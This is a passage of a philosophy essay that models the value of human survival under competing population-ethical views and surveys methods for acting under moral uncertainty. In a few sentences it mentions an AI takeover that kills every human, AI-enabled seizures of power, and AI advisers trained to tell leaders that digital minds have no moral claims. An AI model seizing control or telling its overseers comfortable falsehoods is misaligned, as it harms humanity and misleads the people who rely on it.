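In the illustrative model, O is the expected value of survival, which is 7,060 on the total view and −1,850 on negative utilitarianism. The table shows the value of preventing three lock-ins. The last permanently confines humanity to Earth, with only 10 billion future lives in the same proportions as the mixed future. Their total welfare is 94 and their suffering is 5.

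| What would become permanent (illustrative model) | Total | Critical-level, c = 8 | Thomas's wide, hard view | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad future | +21,060 | +21,060 | +21,060 | +12,150 |
| Mixed future | −2,340 | −2,340 | −2,340 | −1,350 |
| Small population on Earth | +6,966 | −954 | −23.4 | −1,845 |

All four views favour preventing a permanent bad future. They oppose preventing a permanent mixed one, because reopening the question brings back a 10 per cent chance of the bad future. They disagree about the limit on population. On the total view, the limit would lose almost everything of value. On Thomas's view, the 990 billion extra good lives have no weight, and the limit is slightly better because lives under it would be better on average than in the open future.

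On presentism, every figure would be zero if lock-in affected only unborn people. But if AGI greatly extended people's lives, those alive today might spend centuries under whatever regime became permanent, so lock-in could matter a lot on presentism too.

Nobody knows in advance what a lock-in would preserve. Suppose it would preserve the bad future with probability b and the mixed future otherwise. Preventing it is then worth 23,400(b − 0.1) on the total view and 13,500(b − 0.1) on negative utilitarianism. Both values are positive exactly when b is greater than 0.1, the probability that the open future leads to the bad one. The two views can disagree if the lock-in might also restrict the population. For example, if the chances are 10 per cent for the bad future, 60 per cent for the mixed future and 30 per cent for the small population, preventing the lock-in is worth +2,792 on the total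 view and −149 on negative utilitarianism.

A temporary ban on claiming space could therefore attract supporters who want opposite things. Negative utilitarians might hope the ban never ends. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* observes that some environmentalists might hope so too, because they would rather keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve. A supporter of the total view might want the ban only to give people time to plan how to settle space.

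The verdict on the mixed future depends on the model's assumption that nothing better is possible. Suppose that an open future also has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a great future, taken from the mixed future's 90 per cent. Preventing lock-in of the mixed future is then good on the total view if the great future has a total welfare above 56,200, about six times that of the mixed one. On negative utilitarianism, even a great future with no suffering would reduce the 1,350-unit loss from preventing lock-in by only 25 units. Even if every good future were free of suffering, the 10 per cent chance of the bad future would still bring 1,400 expected units of suffering, compared with 500 in the mixed future. Keeping the future open would then be worthwhile on this view only if the chance of the bad future were below about 3.6 per cent.

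### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when trying to do good impartially, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that this rule can recommend harmful lock-ins. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but its authoritarianism would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent.

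Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ is worth

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term measures the effect on existential risk, and the second measures the effect on the quality of the future. The world government is worth 0.01K − 0.05K = −0.04K, so it is a loss whenever K is positive. Maxipok still implies choosing it, because the principle depends only on the change in P.

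With K at 7,060 in the illustrative model, the government is worth −282 on the total view. On negative utilitarianism, making survival certain adds 18.5 units of suffering, and whether the government is good or bad depends on how authoritarian rule changes people's lives. If the rule only makes them less happy, the government is still bad. If it also reduces expected suffering by more than 1 per cent, perhaps by banning cruelty to digital minds, the government is good on negative utilitarianism but still bad on the total view.

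Maxipok would rarely go wrong if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or extremely good. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy, considers three arguments for it, and rejects them all.

Moral convergence might bring any sufficiently good civilisation close to the best one. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A more careful version of the argument is that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy, so they will spend most of their resources on doing good. Some selfish desires have no limit, though. For example, no amount of wealth will satisfy everyone if many people each want to be the richest person in the world. Other people might sincerely devote their resources to a mistaken ideal, such as building endless temples.

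**A ceiling on value.** A future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives seems nearly as good as a future could be. Few of us would give it up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If value has a ceiling not far above such a future, many civilisations might get close to it. But a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so there is probably no similar limit on how bad things can get. Forethought points out that human survival could then have negative expected value. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so even a one in 10²² chance that someone would use them all to create suffering could outweigh the limited good.

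A ceiling on value can therefore make someone oppose survival even if they give suffering no special priority in ordinary cases. In the illustrative model, suppose that extra welfare stops counting once an outcome's total reaches 100. Survival is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 14,000 = −1,310. The permanent small population is worth 94, so preventing it would be a loss of 1,404. (If value depends on the welfare of everyone who ever lives, a large background population can make such a view behave much more like the total view.)

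**How good the best futures are.** If the best uses of resources produce over a thousand times as much value as almost all other likely uses, any future that does not pursue them is worth little by comparison. Some people's experiences suggest that happiness can vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. But sensations such as brightness tend to grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. We might also prefer ten years as good as our best moments to a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Forethought is agnostic, partly because none of this evidence shows what artificially designed minds could feel.

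Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might divide up space, and only some would pursue those uses. If those groups controlled a third of the resources, the future would achieve roughly a third of its potential. This seems to me the strongest argument against Dichotomy, because it doesn't require judging which values are correct.

A last defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. But if nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, preventing an AI takeover has no lasting value either, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. The effects of human extinction might also be less lasting than they seem, since another civilisation could replace ours. Forethought gives a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build one if most mammals survived, and about an even chance that aliens would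 settle our region if no species did. Extinction would then leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements were just like us, the value of survival in the illustrative model would shrink to about +1,765 on the total view and −463 on negative utilitarianism.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Beyond Existential Risk* develops ideas from the essay series *Better Futures*. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making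 the surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

The comparison assumes that F is positive. In the formula, raising S by a small amount changes the total by F times that amount, so it is a loss on any view where F is negative. Raising F is always a gain, because S is a probability. But views can still disagree about work on flourishing, since each has its own F. Forethought notes that on the total view, the best use of a given amount of resources might be a vast population with modest welfare, while on a critical-level view it might be a smaller, happier one. A lock-in that raises F on one view could lower it on the other.

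The ratio of 36 also doesn't measure how much anyone can achieve. Forethought considers this the strongest objection to prioritising better futures, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* offers its proposals only as potential actions.

In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, spent a week debating whether an extra person or donor should focus on reducing extinction risk or on improving futures in which we survive. They voted by placing their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, the organiser's round-up, includes a picture of the final vote but no written tally.

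In the *Discussion Thread*, population ethics affected people's priorities. A negative utilitarian saw nothing bad in extinction itself and wanted to improve future lives. Several others preferred to prevent extinction because they doubted that anyone could improve the far future. One of them added that he distrusted his own values too much to shape the future in detail, and that preventing extinction has the support of more moral views than any other plan for the future.

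Part of the disagreement in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* was verbal. The debate defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore belonged on the "better futures" side. Another contributor objected that few interventions affect only one side, which limits how much practical guidance the debate could give.

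### Concentrated power

Hutchinson thinks that people who focus on the very long term now worry less about extinction and more about a few people using AI to seize extreme power. Alignment looks more promising than it once did, which makes human misuse of obedient AI relatively more important. AI is also advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan to control it, but perhaps too quickly for governments to respond. She adds that American politics offers weaker protection than people might have hoped. She also suspects that fashion and wanting a broad coalition explain part of the change.

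In reply, MacAskill gave a less than 1 per cent chance that some event by 2100 would prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50 per cent chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though somewhat less for effects that people could predict. He also reported a survey at a conference on existential security, in which participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, ahead of misaligned AI and well ahead of biological risks. The survey had only 16 respondents, who may not have been typical even of that conference, so it is weak evidence of a wider shift.

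The case for preventing a global dictatorship does not depend on total utilitarianism. Forethought argues that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator could also avoid anyone who would challenge his moral views. In the illustrative model, a dictatorship that raised the chance of the bad future from 10 to 20 per cent would reduce total welfare by 2,340 and add 1,350 units of suffering.

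A dictator who confined humanity to Earth would be a harder case. Suppose he would bring about the bad future with probability x and the permanent small population otherwise. His rule is a loss on the total view whatever x is, but an improvement on negative utilitarianism if x is below about 13 per cent. The value of preventing the dictatorship can therefore change sign between the two views. However, anyone supporting such a ruler would have to be very sure of his character and of what he would do once nobody could remove him.

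### Can later generations decide for themselves?

MacAskill argues for preserving humanity so that later generations can decide what to do. This option-value argument is also a reason to avoid lock-in, because those generations can't change course if the important choices are already permanent. The argument works only if the people in power are wise enough to recognise a bad future, free to change course, and concerned enough about suffering to do so.

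Forethought imagines future decision-makers who train their AI advisers to tell them that digital minds have no moral claims, or who know that these minds matter but prefer to exploit them. Even compassionate leaders could lose to a majority that disagreed. Earlier decisions might also bind them, especially if groups that did not care about suffering already controlled distant star systems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think it unlikely that everyone will converge on the right values. They find it more plausible that a minority who cared about doing good could bargain with everyone else for much of what they wanted. A good outcome would then depend less on most people being wise and compassionate, but bargaining would also leave room for threats and extortion, which could cancel or outweigh the gains.

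To see how much difference the argument could make in the illustrative model, suppose that if humanity were heading for the bad future, there would be a probability p that later generations would notice and choose extinction instead.

| View | Value of survival | If p = 50% | If p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,060 + 1,400p | +7,760 | +8,460 |
| Critical-level, c = 8 | −940 + 2,200p | +160 | +1,260 |
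| Negative utilitarian | −1,850 + 1,400p | −1,150 | −450 |

The argument matters most on the critical-level view, where survival becomes a gain once p is above about 43 per cent. If wisdom, freedom and concern each had an independent 75 per cent chance of being present, all three would be present 42 per cent of the time, just below that threshold. The relevant chance is probably lower still for the reason Gloor gave, since p applies only when humanity is already heading for the bad future.

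Under negative utilitarianism, survival remains a loss even if later generations always avoid the bad future, because the mixed future also contains suffering. If they avoided the mixed future too, the value of survival would rise only to zero, the same as extinction today. The option to decide later can make survival better than extinction on this view only if our descendants would use it to relieve suffering that would exist even without them, such as the suffering of wild animals or beings on other planets.

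## Can expected moral value settle the disagreement?

Later generations may have centuries to think about population ethics, but people deciding today whether to fund extinction prevention can't wait that long, and many of them are unsure which view is right. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in the total view and 40 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism. Compared with extinction, human survival in the illustrative model is worth +7,060 on the total view and −1,850 on negative utilitarianism. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty look for a rule for deciding what to do when someone's confidence is split like this.

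### Acting on one's favourite theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one has most confidence in. The person above would follow the total view and support preventing extinction. Greaves and Ord object that when there are many theories, even the favourite may be improbable. Someone might have 10 per cent confidence in it and less in each of its rivals. The rule could then require them to choose an option they are 90 per cent sure is much worse than the alternative.

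The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose that someone has 40 per cent confidence in the total view and 60 per cent in a critical-level view, so the critical-level view seems to be their favourite. If the 60 per cent is split equally between critical levels of 7.5 and 8, the total view becomes the favourite. In the illustrative model, survival is a loss at both levels, so splitting the view reverses the recommendation even though the person's confidence that survival is a loss remains the same.

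In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise this objection using two forms of utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the favourite-theory rule, proposed treating two theories as one only if we are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this splits most theories into very narrow versions. Someone might have 2 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. The rule would then require them to do what utilitarianism recommends, even when all 98 versions agreed that the act was wrong.

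One could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which doesn't require counting theories but ignores how much is at stake. If an act has a 51 per cent chance of being permissible and a 49 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, and the alternative is at worst slightly wrong, the act seems reckless.

### Averaging over theories

The expected moral value of an option is its average value across theories, each weighted by one's confidence in it. If V₁ is the option's value on the first theory and p₁ is one's confidence in that theory, the expected moral value is

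p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + …

For the person split 60:40, survival is worth 0.6 × 7,060 − 0.4 × 1,850 = +3,496, so they should support preventing extinction. The calculation treats uncertainty about theories in the same way as uncertainty about which future will happen. Greaves and Ord compare it to locking a bicycle, which is worth doing even though the chance of theft on any given day may be below 5 per cent, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle.

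MacAskill and colleagues defend a more general version, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which may include rights and duties as well as the value of outcomes. They argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims, since we use the same decision theory for uncertainty about biology and history, and about both necessary and contingent truths.

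### How much is at stake on each theory?

The average makes sense only if the theories measure value on the same scale. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two possible populations.

| Population | Average welfare | People | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

Suppose someone is equally confident in the average view and the total view. Choosing B over A loses 25 units on the average view and gains 200 on the total view, so the expected gain from choosing B seems to be ½ × (−25) + ½ × 200 = +87.5. But a theory's verdicts stay the same if we multiply all its values by a million, and doing that to the average view would turn the expected gain into a loss of about 12.5 million. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless, in which case expected moral value is useless here.

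Greaves and Ord survey three ways to make such comparisons. One starts from judgments that the theories share. The total view and presentism agree about how good it is to improve an existing person's life and disagree only about whether future people also count, so it is natural to give a unit of an existing person's welfare the same value on both. The total view and negative utilitarianism also agree about changes that affect only suffering, so the calculation above gave a unit of suffering the same value on both.

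Normalisation uses only the pattern of values that each theory assigns. Range normalisation rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for all of them. This fails for the total view if we consider every possible outcome, because one could always make an outcome better or worse by adding another happy or miserable person. Variance normalisation equalises how widely each theory's values are spread around their average, which can work even without a best or worst option.

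On the universal-scale approach, theories have absolute values on a common scale. A total view on which everything matters twice as much is then a different theory from the ordinary total view, even though the two always recommend the same acts. MacAskill and colleagues defend this approach and suggest that a person's reasons for believing a theory can help her choose between its versions. Suppose Sophie used to give her family extra moral weight but now suspects that everyone matters equally. If she changed her mind because it seems arbitrary whom she is related to, she should probably raise strangers to the level of her family. If she was drawn to the simplicity of impartial utilitarianism, she might instead lower her family to the level of strangers. Her choice of version affects how much influence the impartial view has when she is uncertain.

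### When the total view prevails at low confidence

Greaves and Ord apply expected moral value to a choice between two policies, Safe and Risky. Risky gives each of the C people now alive a small gain g, but adds a probability p that no later generation will exist. Extinction here means only that people have no successors, so nobody dies early. If D future people would otherwise exist, with average welfare d, then on the total view Safe is better by

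p × D × d − C × g.

As long as future lives are good, this grows without limit as D grows. On presentism, Risky is better by C × g, however many future people there might be. The average view might also favour Risky, but only by a limited amount, because adding people cannot move the overall average past the average of those added. Once the possible future population is large enough, the total view therefore determines which policy has more expected moral value. This holds for any nonzero confidence in the total view and any fixed exchange rate between theories. Philosophers call this swamping, or overpowering.

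Swamping can occur even when only one life is at issue. Suppose we could add a person with welfare +3 to a population of N people whose average is +10. The total view counts this as a gain of 3, and the average view as a loss of 7/(N + 1). Even if we multiply the average view's values by a million, its loss is smaller than 3 once N exceeds about 2.3 million. Some philosophers think that adding mediocre lives improves a small population but makes a large one worse, so they have proposed views on which an extra life matters less when there are already many people. Greaves and Ord observe that someone who divides their confidence between the total and average views would do the opposite, siding more readily with the total view when the population is large.

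Whether actual populations are large enough is partly empirical. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. In their example, the present generation could give up 0.1 per cent of its welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and the expected gain is equivalent to 700 million. After subtracting the sacrifice, the total view favours Safe 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view favours Risky. If we compare the theories by their shared content, about 1 per cent confidence in the total view is enough to choose Safe.

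That figure is sensitive to the assumed million-year future. In Thorstad's high-risk scenario, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. The table varies the length of the future and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Expected future centuries | Stakes on the total view, relative to the person-affecting view | Confidence in the total view needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 times | 1% |
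| 1,000 | 9 times | 10% |
| 200 | equal | 50% |
| 4 | total view also favours Risky | no level is enough |

Space settlement gives a more extreme result. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, and that each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Doing so would lower the quality of life of people now alive by 10 per cent for a century. The total view then favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. These estimates all depend on comparing theories by shared content. Greaves and Ord say that swamping is still possible under normalisation, but the conditions for it are more complicated.

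### Averaging critical levels

Critical-level views are harder to swamp, because an extra life makes the same difference on them however many people there are. Suppose that someone has confidence p in the total view and 1 − p in a critical level of c. The expected moral value of adding a life with welfare w is then

p × w + (1 − p) × (w − c) = w − (1 − p)c.

They should therefore act as if the critical level were (1 − p)c. In large populations, the view with this averaged critical level prevails, and it is the total view only if the average is zero.

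In the illustrative model, where future lives have an expected average welfare of 7.06, someone who divides their confidence between the total view and a critical level of 8 should oppose survival only if they are more than 88 per cent confident in the critical level. The total view prevails less easily when the additional lives are very short. On the earlier assumptions, a billion of Hanson's one-hour "spurs" have a total welfare of about +14,000. But someone with only 1 per cent confidence in a critical level of 5 has an averaged level of 0.05, so creating the spurs has an expected value of almost −50 million. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that critical-level views could prevail in this way if the extra lives were mediocre, but think it more reasonable to expect the welfare of future lives to be well above the averaged level.

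### Does swamping discredit the method?

Some results of this kind clearly look like reasons to reject the method. Greaves and Ord imagine a theory on which it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun. Someone who is well over 99.9999 per cent sure that this is extremely bad shouldn't base their decision on the tiny remaining doubt. They also discuss Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging story, in which an unarmed stranger claims to have secret powers and promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely his claim is, he can promise enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive.

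Greaves and Ord think the choice between Safe and Risky is more like insuring a house. It would be foolish to refuse insurance just because a fire is unlikely, and a theory that many informed people accept is much more probable than the mugger's story. They suggest that nobody should have less than about 1 per cent confidence in the total view or a critical-level view. Their estimate for extinction requires 1 per cent, so it only just meets this standard. They also don't find the recommendation repugnant, because most people already think human extinction would be very bad.

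Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another implication. However happy a population is, expected moral value ranks it below some vast population of lives barely above the averaged critical level. If that level is close to zero, this is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion, and it follows even for someone almost certain that the total view is false. They accept that this may be a reason to modify the method when probabilities are extremely small and stakes are extremely high. Some readers will want to reject the method altogether because of swamping. Greaves and Ord consider that reasonable too, but those readers would need another way to decide.

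### Views that the argument leaves out

According to Greaves and Ord, a rival view can avoid being swamped only if its preference for Risky keeps growing without limit as the threatened future population grows. They know of no serious candidate except critical-level views.

Negative utilitarianism also meets the condition, though it is not on their list. If every generation contains some suffering, doubling the number of generations doubles the suffering that extinction would prevent. The view may have few defenders, but it is not merely a mathematical possibility. Knutsson cites Clark Wolf, who defended "negative critical level utilitarianism", a principle for population choices that aims to minimise suffering.

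In the illustrative model, let q be someone's confidence in negative utilitarianism, and suppose they otherwise believe the total view. If both views use the same units, the expected moral value of survival is

7,060(1 − q) − 1,850q = 7,060 − 8,910q.

This is negative only if q is above 7,060/8,910, or 79 per cent. If the future had a thousand times as many people in the same proportions, both stakes would be a thousand times larger, so the threshold would still be 79 per cent.

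Treating uncertainty as a weight on suffering gives the same result. Happiness counts only on the total view, so it gets a weight of 1 − q, while suffering counts fully on both views. The person should therefore act as if suffering mattered 1/(1 − q) times as much as happiness. This weight is 2 when q is 50 per cent. When q is 79 per cent, it is about 4.8, the weight at which survival became a loss in the model.

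The threshold depends on how much suffering ordinary lives contain. It falls to 72 per cent in the earlier variant of the model, where happy lives also contain some suffering. The threshold also depends on the shared units. The universal-scale approach allows another version of negative utilitarianism, on which every unit of suffering matters ten times as much. For someone split between that version and the total view, survival is a loss once q exceeds 28 per cent. The shared content makes the ordinary version more natural, but does not prove that it deserves all of one's confidence.

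Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that fail to rank some outcomes or rank them in cycles. This excludes several person-affecting views, including greedy neutrality. If a theory doesn't rank survival against extinction, it gives us no value to put into the average. MacAskill and colleagues consider ranking one option above another only if it has more expected choiceworthiness however we fill in the missing comparisons. They think this works if a theory leaves only a few options unranked. But suppose someone is 99.99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent confident in a view on which no one's welfare can be compared with anyone else's. There are so many ways to fill in the missing comparisons that almost no option would rank above another, a problem they call infectious incomparability.

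### Giving every theory an equal say

Mogensen points out that swamping requires the exchange rate between theories to stay the same as the population grows. Variance normalisation need not satisfy this condition. Its "narrow" form rescales the theories so that their values have the same variance across only the options available in the choice at hand.

With only two options, the variance depends only on the difference in value between them, so rescaling makes that difference the same size on every theory that isn't indifferent. The method then always recommends the option that is more likely to be better, which is the rule MacAskill and colleagues rejected for ignoring how much is at stake on each theory. In the illustrative model, someone split between the total view and negative utilitarianism should oppose survival once their confidence in negative utilitarianism exceeds 50 per cent,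 rather than 79 per cent.

The choice of method can therefore matter more than one's confidence in each view. Suppose someone is equally confident in the total view, negative utilitarianism and a critical-level view with c = 8. In shared units, survival has an expected moral value of (7,060 − 1,850 − 940)/3 = +1,423. After narrow normalisation, its expected value is negative, because survival is bad on two of the three views.

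MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only for theories that we cannot otherwise compare. The total view, critical-level views and negative utilitarianism share enough content to be compared more directly, so on their approach the 50 per cent threshold probably wouldn't apply to these views. The threshold is more relevant to the average view, because there is no obvious way to convert its values into those of the other views. Mogensen suggests that if the average view favours adding lives with welfare near zero, confidence in it might cancel out confidence in a positive critical level when we evaluate those lives.

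Narrow normalisation also makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. Suppose the choice includes a third option, the bad future for certain, which both the total view and negative utilitarianism rank last. This changes the spread of values on each view, and the confidence in negative utilitarianism needed to oppose survival rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Someone with 60 per cent confidence in negative utilitarianism would prefer extinction to survival if those were the only options, but would prefer survival if they could also choose the bad future.

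MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that removing an option can change which of the remaining options their method recommends. In their example, a manager should hire one candidate when there are three applicants, but a different one if the third withdraws. They still tentatively prefer the narrow form, which uses only the available options, because nobody could calculate the variance over every conceivable option.

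### Why uncertainty tends to lower the value of survival

Mogensen argues that most plausible departures from the total view make survival look worse. Critical levels are usually zero or positive, so averaging them gives a positive level unless one is certain that the level is zero. MacAskill and colleagues argue similarly that someone who is unsure which view is right should give suffering some extra weight. Some reasonable views treat relieving suffering as more important than promoting happiness, and others treat them as equally important, but none treats relieving suffering as less important.

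Inequality is another example, since it is either bad or neutral on plausible views. If its badness adds up across people, a larger future will contain more of it. Some measures of inequality work more like an average and don't grow with the population. But Mogensen notes that if the exchange rate stays fixed, the additive measure will outweigh the others in a large enough population, even for someone who thinks it less likely to be correct.

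Attitudes to risk may have a similar effect. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we should be very cautious when choosing on behalf of future people, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. On one such rule, we square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. In the illustrative model, the 90 per cent chance of avoiding the bad future then counts as only 81 per cent, and the total view's value for survival falls from 7,060 to 4,954. Mogensen doubts Buchak's argument, but he knows of nobody who thinks we should seek risks for future people. Even slight confidence in her view would therefore lower the value of survival somewhat.

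These considerations show whether uncertainty tends to raise or lower the value of survival, but not by how much. A small positive critical level could make survival a loss if the average future life were barely worth living, but survival might remain a large gain after all these adjustments if lives were much better than that. Other views raise the value of survival, including Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake and, if background lives are worse than nothing, the average view.

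### Fanaticism

The more serious problem is that a theory can dominate the average just by having enormous stakes. Baker (2024) gives a simple case in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. On a moderate theory, one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5. On a fanatical theory, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth a million. With 99.999 per cent confidence in the moderate theory, the first option has an expected value of about 10 and the second about 15, so maximizing expected value means acting on the fanatical theory.

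Infinite values make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 1 per cent confidence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, even much lower confidence in it would forbid the lie. But Doug should also have some confidence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options would then be infinitely bad, so their expected values could not rank them. In population ethics, the threshold view creates the same problem if we assign infinite disvalue to any life below the threshold. Any confidence in that view could then determine whether humanity should survive, unless extinction were also infinitely bad on another theory.

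MacAskill and colleagues respond that ordinary decisions under uncertainty have the same problem, as Pascal's Mugging shows, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts this. One common solution is to cap value, but the total view implies that additional happy lives never become less valuable, so someone who takes that view seriously can't simply assume a cap. A cap can also hide real differences. If one option is better by 100,000 on a theory with 49 per cent probability, and the other is better by 10,000 on a theory with 51 per cent probability, the first seems the right choice. With a cap of 100, both differences shrink to about 100, and the second option has the higher expected value.

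Baker also argues that fanatical moral theories are harder to dismiss than the mugger's story, which fits badly with everything we know about the world. Suppose that on one version of negative utilitarianism, suffering matters a million times as much as on the ordinary version. Both versions have the same implications for what to do, so no moral intuition about a particular case could count against only one of them. In the illustrative model, if someone otherwise accepts the ordinary total view, a confidence of about four in a million in the magnified version is enough to make survival a loss. An equally magnified total view would count just as strongly in favor of survival. The answer then depends on how one divides tiny amounts of confidence between magnified theories, and it is hard to see what could justify any particular division.

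Normalisation prevents this by making the size of a theory's numbers irrelevant, but Baker thinks it also ignores real differences in what is at stake. Suppose someone is equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, they should give much more time and money to charity than to bowling, because far more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalisation gives the two theories equal influence. Baker concludes that expected choiceworthiness is much less plausible than rivals that avoid fanaticism, such as acting on one's favourite theory or letting theories negotiate in an imagined parliament.

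### Other objections to maximising expected choiceworthiness

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces both swamping and the comparison problem to the rule's use of the value an option has according to each theory. Makins would instead use how much one would desire the option, supposing that the theory were true. Someone who supposed that suffering mattered a million times more than they had thought might not care about it a million times as much. This would limit the influence of magnified theories, but two people with the same confidence in each theory could reach different conclusions about extinction because their suppositional desires differed in strength.

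Côté (2023) raises a more basic difficulty in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. Côté also argues that other theories of what to do under moral uncertainty have pathological results on those assumptions, so giving up expected choiceworthiness would not be enough to avoid the problem.

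Critics also object that maximising expected choiceworthiness demands too much, which matters if a small chance that the total view is true could require large sacrifices for future generations. Defenders reply that one's own interests count among the reasons for and against an option. Sung argues in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* that, if we accept this reply, acts we normally admire as going beyond duty become impermissible, and some we consider permissible but slightly bad become obligatory.

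Finally, a slight change in confidence can reverse what the rule recommends. In the illustrative model, a donor who is 79 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism should favour a measure that only prevents extinction, but a donor who is 80 per cent confident should oppose it. Many people would rather divide their donations among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. They propose an account based on bargaining that does.

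## Can portfolios, parliaments or bargains satisfy several views at once?

Averaging over theories requires an exchange rate between them, and a slight change in confidence in the theories can reverse the result. A donor could instead look for a plan that each view accepts by its own standards, whether by combining several projects, imagining how the theories would negotiate, or making a deal with someone who holds a different view.

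### Combining projects so that no view opposes the whole

In the illustrative model, a small shift from the bad future to the mixed one offsets the suffering that preventing extinction adds. The table shows what a bundle of the two is worth on three views.

| Shift in probability (illustrative model) | Total | Critical-level, c = 8 | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point from extinction to survival | +70.6 | −9.4 | −18.5 |
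| 0.137 points from the bad to the mixed future | +32.1 | +32.1 | +18.5 |
| Both together | +102.7 | +22.7 | 0 |

If the shift away from the bad future is larger than 0.137 points, the bundle is good on all three views, so the donor doesn't need an exchange rate or a probability for each view. Such a bundle can also be acceptable on the threshold view. If no happiness can outweigh lives at −50, a shift of about 0.21 points away from the bad future prevents as many of those lives as survival adds.

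The donor needs to know how likely the bad future is. If it follows survival with probability q, negative utilitarianism requires a shift of q + 0.037 points for each point of extinction prevented. A donor who thought q could be between 5 and 30 per cent could use the upper figure and aim for 0.337 points. The work on the bad future also has to succeed, because otherwise the donor has only prevented extinction.

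Michael St Jules develops the general idea in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020). His main example is a portfolio of projects for people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. Each project might harm one of the other groups, but a donor who divides the money in the right proportions can expect to help all three, even on the most pessimistic estimates. St Jules thinks it is irrational to choose a portfolio that is worse than another on some plausible view and no better on any other. He also favours portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every plausible view, but calls this more of a personal preference. This preference gives doing nothing a special status, which consequentialists usually reject.

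One commenter objected that if a donor can add up a project's effects, a portfolio that is good in the worst case must contain a project that is good in the worst case by itself, so the donor could fund just that project. St Jules replied that the worst cases for different projects may not coincide. If one project is worth −1 exactly when another is worth 2, and vice versa, the pair is always worth 1.

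The objection is serious in the illustrative model, where work on the bad future is good by itself on all three views. The reason to add extinction prevention is that it might achieve more for the money on the total view. If moving a point from the bad future costs k times as much as moving a point from extinction, extinction prevention is the better use of money on the total view when k is above 234/70.6, or about 3.3. At that ratio, the work needed to satisfy negative utilitarianism takes 31 per cent of the budget, and at k = 10 it takes 58 per cent. A supporter of the total view who prefers extinction prevention therefore has to give up a large part of the budget to satisfy negative utilitarians.

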